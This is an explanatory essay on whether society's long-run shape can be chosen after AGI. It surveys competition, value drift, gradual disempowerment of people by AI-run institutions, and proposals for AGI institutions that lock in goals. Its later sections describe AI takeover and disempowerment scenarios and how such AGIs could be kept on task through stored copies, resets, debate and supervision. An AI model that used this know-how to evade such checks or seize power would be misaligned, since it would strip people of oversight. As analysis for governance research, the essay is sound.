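# Can Humanity Choose the Long-Run Shape of Society After AGI?

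## What it would mean to choose the future

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all human work more cheaply or better than humans can. If someone builds it, people may be able to decide what kind of society exists for centuries, including who holds power, which values the law protects, and how much anyone may change. Several philosophers and AI researchers think so because AGI systems could serve as government officials that never die or change their minds. Others expect competition between states and firms, drifting values, or the momentum of technology to keep changing society regardless of what anyone wants, and some of them would regret it if society stopped changing.

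This definition of AGI follows Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Superintelligence is a stronger notion. *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, uses the word for AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. Arguments about enforcing a chosen social order mostly require only AGI, but arguments about asking a machine what society should aim for require superintelligence, because the machine would have to judge better than the people asking it.

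### Where AI stands in late 2026

MacAskill raises the question now because companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost no one has described what should come after it. He argues that unless people settle on some aim, they will get whatever markets and rivalry between states produce, and that decisions made during the transition could set the course of society indefinitely.

Researchers dispute how near that transition is. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which is updated with new results on mostly software tasks, gives a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025. By May 2026 METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.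 On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps four-fifths of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

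It was still enough to change the forecasts of a well-known group, the AI Futures Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than do without it. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to AGI, though they mean office work and Assadi's definition also includes plumbing. They also assume that no one deliberately slows development very much, and whether to slow it is one of the choices in dispute.

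*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the extrapolation. It compares METR-style horizons, inferred from models' general benchmark scores, with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the explanation, according to METR, is that its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs are messier and depend on context that a newcomer lacks. Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt 2027 but a much weaker reason to doubt 2040, because the horizon inside OpenAI also grew between June and October, though more slowly than the forecasts implied.

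### Chosen and unchosen outcomes

Assadi counts a future as chosen if it falls within the "bargaining range" of the actors who were dominant before it began, meaning that it is one of the outcomes they could have agreed to in a deal. Humanity can therefore choose its future without everyone agreeing on a plan. He contrasts this with an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

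So a compromise counts as choosing the future. Suppose one bloc of states wants the whole world under religious law, another wants it secular, and they agree to divide the territory and let people move between the halves. Neither bloc gets its first choice, but both prefer the deal to fighting, both know roughly what they are agreeing to, and their preferences shape the world that results. If a choice had to match someone's first preference, laws that parliaments pass by compromise wouldn't count as chosen either.

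Assadi gives the spread of farming as an example of an outcome outside the range. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than the hunter-gatherers around them, but their land fed more people, and over thousands of years the larger populations won the fights over territory. Nobody ever weighed farming against foraging on behalf of the species. Assadi thinks that if people had been able to, most would probably not have chosen to destroy the foraging way of life.

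The test is permissive. Competition can be part of a chosen future if someone set it up on purpose, as legislators do when they let firms compete for customers. The choice can also be made by a few people. Assadi would say that humanity had chosen its future if "some group of humans" once decided what goals to give the AGIs that run things, and by that standard a dictator's plan for the species qualifies. A future can therefore be chosen without being fair, democratic or good, and unchosen without being bad.

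The harder problem is that people can choose the long run only if they know something about what their decisions will lead to, and Assadi leaves open whether they ever could. Every great power might gladly sign a treaty that leads, two hundred years later, to a world none of them foresaw or would have wanted. They would have chosen the treaty, but it is much less clear that they would have chosen the world that followed. Getting the powers to agree removes one obstacle to choosing the future, but it doesn't help them foresee the results of what they agree to.

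### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

People who call change unavoidable may be making any of three claims:

- no one can stop it;
- no one can control its direction;
- stopping it would be bad.

For example, rivalry between states might make it impossible to halt the automation of paid work, even if everyone would be better off halting it, while each government could still use taxes and law to decide who receives the income. Then only the claim that states cannot stop automation would be true. Or states might be able to enforce a ban without great sacrifice, but not know how to steer automation's effects on politics and family life once they allow it. Then only the claim that they cannot direct it would be true. Or they might be able to both stop and direct automation, and a ban might still be a mistake because it would leave curable diseases uncured.

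The distinction matters because writers often support one claim and conclude another. Evidence that no government could hold back a profitable technology is not evidence that governments cannot shape how people use it. A moral case for letting society develop freely is no reason to think it will stay free to do so. And someone who shows that AGI could freeze a political order has answered the claim about stopping, but has not shown whether anyone should want to freeze one.

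### What people could choose

People who want to choose the future have different aims. The most ambitious is to specify a finished society in detail, including its economy, its customs and perhaps its religion, and then work to reach and preserve it. MacAskill calls this utopianism. He observes that utopias from Plato's *Republic* onwards have tended to look dystopian to later readers, and he expects the same of any that people design today.

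A more modest aim is to choose rules and let society keep changing within them. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts visions that name a destination with those that specify a "generator", meaning conditions or processes that should produce good outcomes without deciding in advance what those are. Liberal pluralism is the clearest example. Groups pursue their own ideas of a good life, no group may impose its idea on the rest, and anyone may leave. As the survey also notes, the right to leave means little unless some higher authority can overrule a group that traps its members, but nobody can leave the reach of that authority.

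The least committal aim is only to keep options open. MacAskill's "viatopia", an intermediate state of society on track for a near-best future, is one example. People would avoid catastrophes and irreversible commitments, build up knowledge, and put off the larger decision. Someone with this aim treats the arrangement as transitional, whereas a liberal pluralist might want its rules to be permanent. People could also adopt none of these aims and deal with the most urgent problem, then the next, which the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering.

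Rules can last a long time without preventing society from changing. Americans have lived under the same constitution for more than two centuries, during which they abolished slavery, gave women the vote and turned a farming country into an industrial one. They also amended the constitution itself, using the procedure it sets out. An AGI could in principle enforce a constitution far more strictly than any court, but how much change that prevented would depend on what the constitution covered. Languages, faiths and economic systems could come and go for a million years under a constitution that banned only conquest, slavery and the closing of borders to people who want to leave, but not under one that specified the curriculum of every school.

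Even people who want only to keep options open have to hold something fixed. MacAskill's conditions for viatopia include enough stability that no one can easily overturn its structures. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists as an unproven assumption the idea that institutions for preserving options can survive without becoming a new kind of permanent order. All three aims fix something, but they differ in how much.

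### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on early events that could have gone otherwise. Most Brazilians speak Portuguese and most of their neighbours speak Spanish, largely because of which crown colonised which coast five centuries ago. Path dependence alone is not much use to anyone trying to choose the future. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adds two conditions: the effect must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must make a predictable difference to how good the future is. People cannot use an early event to choose the future if nobody could have foreseen its consequences, however enormous they are.

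Lock-in is the stronger idea, and writers define it in several ways. The word suggests a state that society cannot escape. MacAskill objects that this leaves out one of the most important cases, in which rulers could change the system whenever they liked but never do. According to *what is lock in*, Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023) call a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The same survey of definitions reports a narrower one from the physicist Jess Riedel, who ties lock-in to a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level. If that body is an AGI whose values do not change, those values are locked in.

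MacAskill prefers a definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman. Before a lock-in event, it is notably uncertain how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have any real probability. Suppose ten political systems each have a one-in-ten chance of becoming dominant, and then a war leaves only two with a serious chance. The war counts as a lock-in event, even though neither system dominates yet and both may change a good deal before one does. A society can also be locked into a cycle of booms and busts, without ever staying the same for a decade.

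Under this definition, nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty must disappear before lock-in occurs, so lock-in is a matter of degree. In Forethought's essay, for example, MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control. He offers the number as his own view, without a calculation.

Choosing an outcome does not make it permanent, as most treaties show. An outcome can also become permanent without anyone choosing it. Assadi describes how this might happen if technology stops advancing. With nothing new to disrupt them, whichever practices competition favours could stay dominant indefinitely.

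### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Theories of competition can identify the conditions under which no one's wishes would make much difference to the outcome, but they leave open whether those conditions will hold after AGI. Similarly, an engineer might show that a machine could preserve and enforce a set of goals for millions of years. This would refute the claim that stopping change is physically impossible, but we still wouldn't know whether anyone will build the machine or what goals they would give it.

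A single profitable technology that governments held back is enough to disprove the claim that they never can, but history is a weaker guide to how long a choice could last after AGI. MacAskill compares the past to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves wildly and then settles, so constant upheaval so far does not prove that upheaval will continue. Past rulers died and could not fix the values of their successors, and AGI might remove both limits. Assadi argues that people today have unusual freedom to ignore competitive pressure, partly because they are far richer than subsistence requires and partly because technology changes too fast for competition to weed out inefficient customs, but warns that neither condition is guaranteed to last.

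Economic models of planning bear on whether a central authority with enormous computing power could run an economy well enough to carry out a chosen design, but their results depend on what the modeller assumes the planner can know. Experiments with current AI systems directly measure how these systems shift opinions or form conventions, but only over minutes or weeks, so applying the results to centuries requires many further assumptions. Philosophical analysis can show whether the idea of a superintelligence that sets society's goals is confused, but not how likely such a machine is. Only ethical argument bears directly on whether to attempt a permanent choice at all, and it still depends on the other methods for facts, because the case for trying depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed.

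## Theories on which no one chooses: competition and drift

Assadi judges whether competition has led to an evolutionary future by what people wanted beforehand, even if they approve of the result later. In an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that the inhabitants of almost any future will probably think their world reasonable, because many things work better when the people involved prefer them that way. If competition had produced workers who cared only about work, they would approve of a world of nothing but work, even though nobody had chosen it.

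### How competition could decide the outcome

One way competition could settle the long-run shape of society is for a set of practices to win and never be dislodged. Farmers displaced foragers, but their victory wasn't final, because industry later transformed farming societies. Rapid invention keeps interrupting such contests, but Assadi expects it to slow eventually, because the laws of nature are fixed and most tasks probably have a best method, which engineers can approach but never beat. Competition would then have time to produce a lasting winner.

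A slowdown might also end the prosperity that lets people ignore competition. People in most countries live well above subsistence because output has grown faster than population. The economist Robin Hanson calls this period the "dreamtime", when people can hold opinions and follow customs that do nothing for their survival, such as banning genetic engineering or choosing to have no children. If population keeps growing after output stops, the surplus disappears.

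Population may not keep growing. The usual argument that it will is that groups with many children, such as the Amish, will make up an ever larger share of humanity. Assadi himself recommends a research note that disputes this argument, claiming that parents passing on a taste for large families is not enough to guarantee long-run growth. The case for continued growth is stronger for minds that run on computers, since their owners could copy them as fast as they could buy hardware.

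Competition could also change what the competitors want. It would then be too late to stop it, because whoever made the decision would already have the values that won. Assadi's main example is digital minds, which might be AI systems or scanned human brains. Firms could copy the best workers and edit them to suit their tasks, so many generations could pass in a short time. The survivors might concentrate better and enjoy their jobs more, or they might just be more afraid of doing them badly. Traits with no economic value would shrink, as the hind legs of whales did. In an extreme case that Nick Bostrom describes, the minds lose conscious experience because it does not help them compete. Firms could bring all this about without wanting to, just by copying the workers that perform best.

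This case depends on uncontrolled copying. If an enforced law limited who could copy a mind and which traits they could edit, the law would shape the minds instead. It is unclear whether anyone could enforce such a law everywhere.

Space is the other example, and there the argument has a mathematical form. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled settlers who land at a star, build up resources, and launch ships ("seeds") towards other stars. Suppose a colony launches N seeds, and A is the number it must launch for one, on average, to survive the trip. Then the number of surviving seeds per colony is

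G = N / A.

Suppose a colony at the front launches 2,000 seeds and one in a thousand survives, so two survive and G is 2. The colony could have left earlier with only enough resources for 1,000 seeds, still replaced itself, and got ahead of its neighbours. If any colony does this, its descendants become the new front. This continues until G falls to 1 and no colony can go faster without dying out. At that point, a colony that uses any resources for art, comfort or its own citizens falls behind.

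Hanson explicitly assumes that settlers differ in their values or can change, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the expansion lasts long enough for selection to work. He also assumes that unclaimed stars belong to whoever arrives first, because no one can enforce property rights against ships travelling near the speed of light.

The number of generations also matters. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's ships make short hops, which gives selection many generations to work on. Ships that cross very long distances in one trip would pass through only a few. Hanson himself does not treat the race as inevitable. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he made the result depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

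Other writers applied the idea more generally. In 2002 Bostrom listed the erosion of our core values by evolution among the risks to humanity's long-term potential. He returned to the subject in 2004, and the blogger Scott Alexander took it up in *Meditations on Moloch* in 2014. Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013, later updated) describes both accounts as scenarios in which unchecked selection leads to results unrelated to moral value or opposed to it.

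Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, called the danger "value erosion". Unlike "evolutionary future", the term implies a loss. Assadi writes that an evolutionary future would count as value erosion only if it fell drastically short of what humanity could have achieved, and he leaves open whether it would. Competitive success and moral worth are different properties, so it would be odd if they matched perfectly, but competition also produced much of what people value today.

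### World government

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, and a strong defensive advantage. A world government could ban a practice that gives a competitive advantage but that nobody wants to see spread. Bostrom's concept of a singleton, a single decision-making body at the highest level, is broader than a world government because it could also be an AI. According to Tomasik, Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton.

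The long-run trend gives this some support. Single cells joined into animals, and bands of foragers gave way to cities, empires and a world economy. But Assadi thinks the simpler observation that no state has ever ruled the whole world also deserves weight.

States could form a world government voluntarily. International bodies now have little power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it finds building a bomb, but it has no army. A new ideology could change this faster than we would expect from looking at existing institutions. Someone in the year 600 asking which state might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have compared Persia with Byzantium and would not have foreseen the rise of Islam.

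The other route is conquest, which Assadi links to uneven growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and he suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from about 15% to, say, 95%. That figure is too high for the parallel, because Britain's output grew about seventeenfold relative to the rest of the world's, and the same relative growth from 15% would give a country about three-quarters of world output.

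Even 95% might not be enough. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery aimed at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Several countries might also speed up at once. On the other hand, a country that alone learned to block nuclear missiles might not need a large economic lead.

The government would then have to last. If it ruled for a million years and broke up, competition could still shape most of the time after that. Hanson suspects that a world government would decay without rivals to keep it efficient. The economist Bryan Caplan instead fears that a totalitarian world state would be unusually stable, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Both think such a state might perform badly, but they disagree about whether that would bring it down. Since the state would have no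 rival to conquer it, Caplan's view seems more plausible to the extent that AGI could replace disloyal officials. Whether AGI could do this is a technical question.

### Coordination without a world government

People sometimes solve shared problems without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, and drew lots for where each boat would start. Every day each boat moved one spot along, so everyone got a turn at the good spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. States did something similar when they agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

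Rivals with more at stake find it harder to reach a deal. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why even rational states may fail to reach one that both would prefer to war, and Assadi applies his explanation to the long-run future.

Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100, war would cost each of them 10, and both know that the stronger has a 60% chance of winning. The stronger state can expect 50 from fighting, and the weaker 30. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war, so Fearon asks why they would ever fight.

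One obstacle is private information. If the stronger state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%, it will refuse any offer below 80, while its rival, who still believes the chance is 60%, will offer no more than 70. Announcing the weapon would not help, since a state without one would make the same announcement. Showing the weapon might give the rival a chance to counter it. The United States has this problem when it wants to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack but doesn't want to reveal how.

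The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose both states know everything and agree to give the stronger one 60% of the province. The land will make that state stronger still, and it may come back for the rest, so the weaker state might prefer to fight now. People within a country can sign a contract and rely on the courts to enforce it, but no court can force sovereign states to comply.

AI might weaken both obstacles. AI negotiators could work through complicated deals and warn leaders about the likely results of their actions. Assadi suggests that better foresight in Berlin, St Petersburg and Vienna might have prevented the First World War, because the leaders there expected a limited conflict. Such warnings would reduce mistakes, but Fearon's two obstacles can exist even when no one makes a mistake, because a perfectly rational negotiator can still have secrets and a reason to break its word.

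Verification addresses the problem of secrecy between states. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and states might use one to share only the facts that matter for a deal. But the proof wouldn't show that the underlying data was accurate, so inspectors would still need to confirm that the numbers described real missiles. Reliable lie detectors would help leaders prove how determined they are, but today's are unreliable.

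Assadi discusses two proposals for making commitments binding. Jon Hovi and colleagues suggested that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they cheat. The same arrangement could secure a peace treaty. More speculatively, Bostrom and Carl Shulman proposed that rivals could jointly build machines to enforce their agreements, so that neither side could back out once the machines were running.

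Each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the design. The 2015 Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, showed how hard that may be. It asked entrants to write software for a nuclear disarmament treaty that would compare a measurement of an object with that of a trusted warhead and tell inspectors only "yes" or "no". The code had to look honest to expert readers while containing a hidden flaw. The winning program changed how many bytes it analysed during a real inspection, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to take credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

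That trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs about what code does, but such proofs cannot rule out misunderstandings about what the code was meant to do. Some writers expect AGI systems to solve the problem by showing each other their code. Assadi doubts this because systems built like today's might understand their own neural networks little better than people understand their brains. Technology may also improve deception as fast as it improves transparency.

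Another difficulty is that a treaty-enforcing machine would need enough force to punish a great power that broke its word. A worldwide system of such machines would be close to a world government, and would raise the same worries about who controls it and how long it would last.

Coordination would also be easier if people wanted more similar things. Assadi considers several reasons why they might. Richer people have less to gain from seizing their neighbours' wealth, political opponents might agree once they know more about which policies work, and moral views might converge through careful thought. None of these is certain, and convergence is good news only if it comes from reflection, because competition could also produce it by eliminating everyone who wanted something else.

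### Defensive advantage

If holding territory is much easier than taking it, a group can ignore its competitors without needing an agreement. The people of the Andaman Islands kept foraging while farmers took over the continents, because the sea protected them until navigation improved.

Something similar may happen in space. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing in one can affect another. Defence may become dominant much sooner if attacking across interstellar distances is hard, but Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will ultimately favour attack or defence. Timing also matters, because a defensive advantage that arrives after competition has changed everyone's values would protect the changed values.

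### Putting numbers on it

Assadi combines the three conditions in an inequality, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the others)

He gives no numbers. As an illustration, suppose there is a 70% chance that no lasting world government forms. If none does, there is a 60% chance that strong coordination also fails, and if both are missing, a 50% chance that defence has no strong advantage. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%. The second and third figures have to be conditional because distrust that prevents a world government may also prevent treaties.

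The figure is a minimum because an evolutionary future could happen even if one of the conditions were met. For example, a world government might have the power to stop competition and never use it. But the inequality assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. If it is only 80% likely then, the minimum falls to 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168. Assadi adds that these are probabilities for a world in which humanity neither goes extinct nor loses power to AI first. If there is a 10% chance that either happens, the minimum falls from 0.168 to about 0.151.

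Assadi concludes from the inequality that to be very confident that humanity will choose its future, people must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will be met. That follows, but they need not be very confident about any particular condition. Someone who gives each condition a 63% chance, given that the others have failed, gets a minimum of only about 5% for the chance that humanity will not choose. The formula does rule out dismissing that danger while doubting that any of the three conditions will be met. The minimum depends on the inputs, and no one has good evidence for those.

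### Competing now and choosing later

Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano dispute the idea that competition must destroy the competitors' values. As Tomasik recounts their argument, anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources first, whatever they want the resources for. An altruist who hopes to fill the universe with happy people would expand as fast as a rival, to keep the rival from taking all the stars, and use the resources to make people happy later.

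Animals could not postpone their goals until the competition ends because they act on short-term drives, and people can do it only imperfectly because their children and successors have values of their own. Minds that can plan ahead and copy their goals exactly would have neither problem. In Hanson's race, an instruction to build a good society after the race is over would add almost nothing to the weight of a ship that already carried the knowledge to build a colony, so selection would barely favour one patient settler over another.

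The strategy requires a time when it is safe to stop competing, so Assadi treats it as part of the case for defensive advantage. If attackers can always seize what others have saved, that time never comes. The strategy also requires people to give up consumption now for benefits that may be very far in the future.

Tomasik accepts that the argument gives altruism a plausible chance of surviving but doubts that altruists would do especially well. He points out that corporations, armies and rich individuals also plan ahead. Selfish people can invest in AGI companies and try to influence what AGI values, and those who expect to live for billions of years would care about the distant future for their own sake. He guesses that the balance between selfish and altruistic forces might stay roughly as it is among today's elites. He adds that it is easy to construct theoretical arguments for dramatic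 changes, often in both directions.

This doubt weakens the hope that the future will be kind more than it weakens the idea that people can choose it. If every patient group keeps its share, the outcome still reflects what powerful groups wanted at the start, and a compromise among them would count as chosen. Christiano's own argument is a bigger problem for choice. He expects selection to favour patience, so that people's concern for their own near future, which accounts for most of what they want today, eventually dies out. A world run entirely by those who care about the next million years could be good, but competition would still have determined whose wishes counted.

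Tomasik's other reason for doubt is that values change even when selection is weak. Shakers forbade procreation, which reduced their numbers, and Catholics forbade contraception, which increased theirs, but most modern changes in values have little to do with who has more children. A group that waited centuries to spend the resources it had won might no longer want what its founders wanted.

### Institutions that stop needing people

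People could lose control of the future without anyone defeating them. On this view, governments and markets serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers, as well as customers with wages to spend. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence protects people at least as much as voting or boycotts do, and that it is easy to overlook because no one has ever lived without it.

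Kulveit and colleagues base their economic argument on consumer spending, which makes up about 70% of US output, and on the share of output paid to labour, which has been about 60% for over a century. They argue that if AI does the work more cheaply, wages will shrink, and so will most people's influence over what the economy produces. In what they call relative disempowerment, people might still live comfortably on benefits or investments while production increasingly served other purposes. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and even basic necessities become unaffordable.

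For states, they point to governments funded mainly by oil revenue. Such a government doesn't need to tax its citizens much, so it has less reason to listen to them, and it can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position. It might also have automated police and soldiers, which would not refuse orders or join an uprising.

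The same could happen to culture. Customs that ruined the communities practising them have usually disappeared along with those communities. If AI systems create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea can survive without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example: "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now adopt the character easily.

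The obvious remedies can make matters worse. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Giving people shares in AI companies might not be enough. England's landed aristocracy owned much of the country's wealth and still lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. Laws requiring human oversight raise firms' costs, so firms will try to evade them, and countries that adopt them alone may fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect such laws to delay the problem at best, though they think intervention is still possible.

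Competition drives much of this process, since firms and states that keep people in charge tend to lose to those that don't. A world government, one of Assadi's three remedies, would remove the rivalry between states but could stop depending on its citizens. It might therefore prevent an evolutionary future and still leave almost everyone powerless. Whether that future counted as chosen would depend on whether some group of people had set the government's goals.

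Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, used a simulation to try to estimate how long the process would take. In the simulation, people irreversibly lost the capacity to govern within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with measures such as procedures for contesting AI decisions. The equations assume that each loss of capacity leads to further losses, so the results illustrate the theory but don't test it.

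Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to that assumption. He argues that in *Gradual Disempowerment* every feedback makes the problem worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas in reality people notice what is happening and organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

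He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's welfare systems and labour laws may absorb some of the shock, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how firms use AI. He therefore thinks a single "global and permanent" loss of power is unlikely.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. His examples also come from economies that still needed workers. A strike by screenwriters works if studios can't make films without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken as machines replace the strikers and the police. They and Jedlička therefore disagree largely about timing. His history is good evidence that people will resist, but little evidence that they could still win after losing their economic leverage. Differences between countries will last only if the countries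 that protect people can keep up with those that don't.

The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so a government can stay responsive to its citizens after much of its income stops coming from their work. Strong institutions may be able to survive when the government depends somewhat less on its citizens. But Norwegians still pay taxes, run the ministries and serve in the army, and there has not yet been a country whose citizens do none of these things.

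### Values that wander

In essays from 2023 and 2024, Hanson set out a theory of "cultural drift". As Kulveit and colleagues summarize it, he argues that the feedback that once selected customs good for human welfare has weakened, so culture could drift into catastrophic harm, though not necessarily on the scale of extinction. The theory requires neither conquest nor machines that replace people.

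People copy customs from one another with small changes, some helpful and some harmful. When many poor societies competed, one that adopted a disastrous custom was likely to collapse or copy a more successful neighbour. Rich and secure societies can keep a harmful custom for a long time. Their values still change, but nothing reliably corrects the harmful changes.

Random drift in values could matter over centuries, as a simple random walk shows. If a value moves one step in a random direction each generation and nothing pulls it back, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of generations, reaching about ten steps after 100 generations. With even a modest pull towards the starting point, the distance levels off. Real cultures do not move at random, and no one has measured the size of the steps, so the model illustrates why drift is a concern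 but cannot be used to predict how fast values will change.

Drift and competition cannot both dominate for long, because competition changes values when selection is strong, whereas drift requires selection to be weak. If drift made a rich society unable to sustain itself, groups with different customs could replace it, and selection would return. Assadi's remedy for competition, a world government, might prevent that by protecting everyone from competition, but it could also prolong drift, which it would then have to prevent by other means.

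People can also guide culture on purpose. Kulveit and colleagues mention education, public criticism and the promotion of particular values. These can help a society notice a bad custom and drop it before it causes a collapse. They help less if the values of the teachers and critics have drifted too, because they will judge the change by their new standards.

The hardest objection to Hanson's worry is that it assumes customs which survived competition were broadly good for people. The spread of farming suggests otherwise. A custom can help a society outcompete others while making its members miserable, and dropping such a custom would be an improvement. Tomasik observes that some people will welcome future changes in values as moral progress, while others will be horrified at the loss of things they cherish.

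## Technical analysis of whether AGI could make a choice permanent

An institution that kept its goals indefinitely, and that no one could dislodge, could prevent competition and drift from moving society far from a chosen course. No government has ever managed this, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible. They think that if most of the great powers founded such an institution together and armed it against attack, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

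Finnveden and colleagues make a claim about what people could do, and say much less about what people will do. They define lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about the long run, as judged by an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still can't predict things like the weather. By this definition, human extinction is a lock-in event, and so is the departure of colonists in so many directions that nobody can ever coordinate them again. They worry most about "global value lock-in", after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt values outside that set.

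### An institution made of AGIs

MacAskill's version of the scheme, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, has several steps, each of which depends on an assumption. A dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution trains an AGI to understand it and have the goal of enforcing it. The power puts the army and police, which by then are also machines, under that AGI, and stores copies of the AGI in many places. From time to time, the power starts up an original copy to check that the AGIs in service still have the same goal.

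The first assumption is that a mind can hold a goal in enough detail, which writing can't do. The people who wrote the Bible recorded too few of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology. An AGI could spend years discussing borderline cases with an institution's founders, and if scientists learn to scan brains, the institution could keep the founders' own minds and ask them. Finnveden and colleagues admit that this won't work for every set of values, since some values oppose being locked in.

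Developers must then be able to give an AGI the goal they intend. No one knew how to do this reliably in 2022, but the founders would face an easier problem than AI companies do. They need only human-level AI. They can use slow and expensive methods, because a dominant institution can forbid any faster rival. And the AGI's values need not match theirs exactly, since the alternative is to hand power to later generations of humans, whose values would also differ.

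Enforcement depends on the institution already being dominant. It would have to stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it doesn't govern. With AGIs that far outnumber everyone else, it could easily carry out the necessary surveillance.

Storage is the most secure step, because engineers already know how to do it. Suppose each copy of a stored bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping between two checks. If the system keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. Calculations can use the same method, and squaring the number of operations only doubles the redundancy each one needs. The method assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy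 inside it, so the institution would spread copies around the Earth and eventually beyond it. The worst natural disasters threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sun, and machines with another source of energy could keep running until it clears.

### Learning without changing

Error correction can keep an AGI's stored data intact, but an AGI that runs a country also has to learn. Humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If AGIs do the same, new knowledge might shift their goals even if the hardware works perfectly. Designers could avoid this problem if they were able to keep the goals in a separate part of the system that learning never changed, but Finnveden and colleagues don't assume that they can.

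One proposed remedy is to let AGI copies that have learned very little make the final decisions. For an important decision, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AGI, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a ruling. Because the briefing could sway the ruling, the institution briefs several copies in different ways and has them debate. It frequently resets systems that do routine work to a tested state. Some jobs, such as research, require long experience, so less experienced copies supervise the researcher and must approve each new design.

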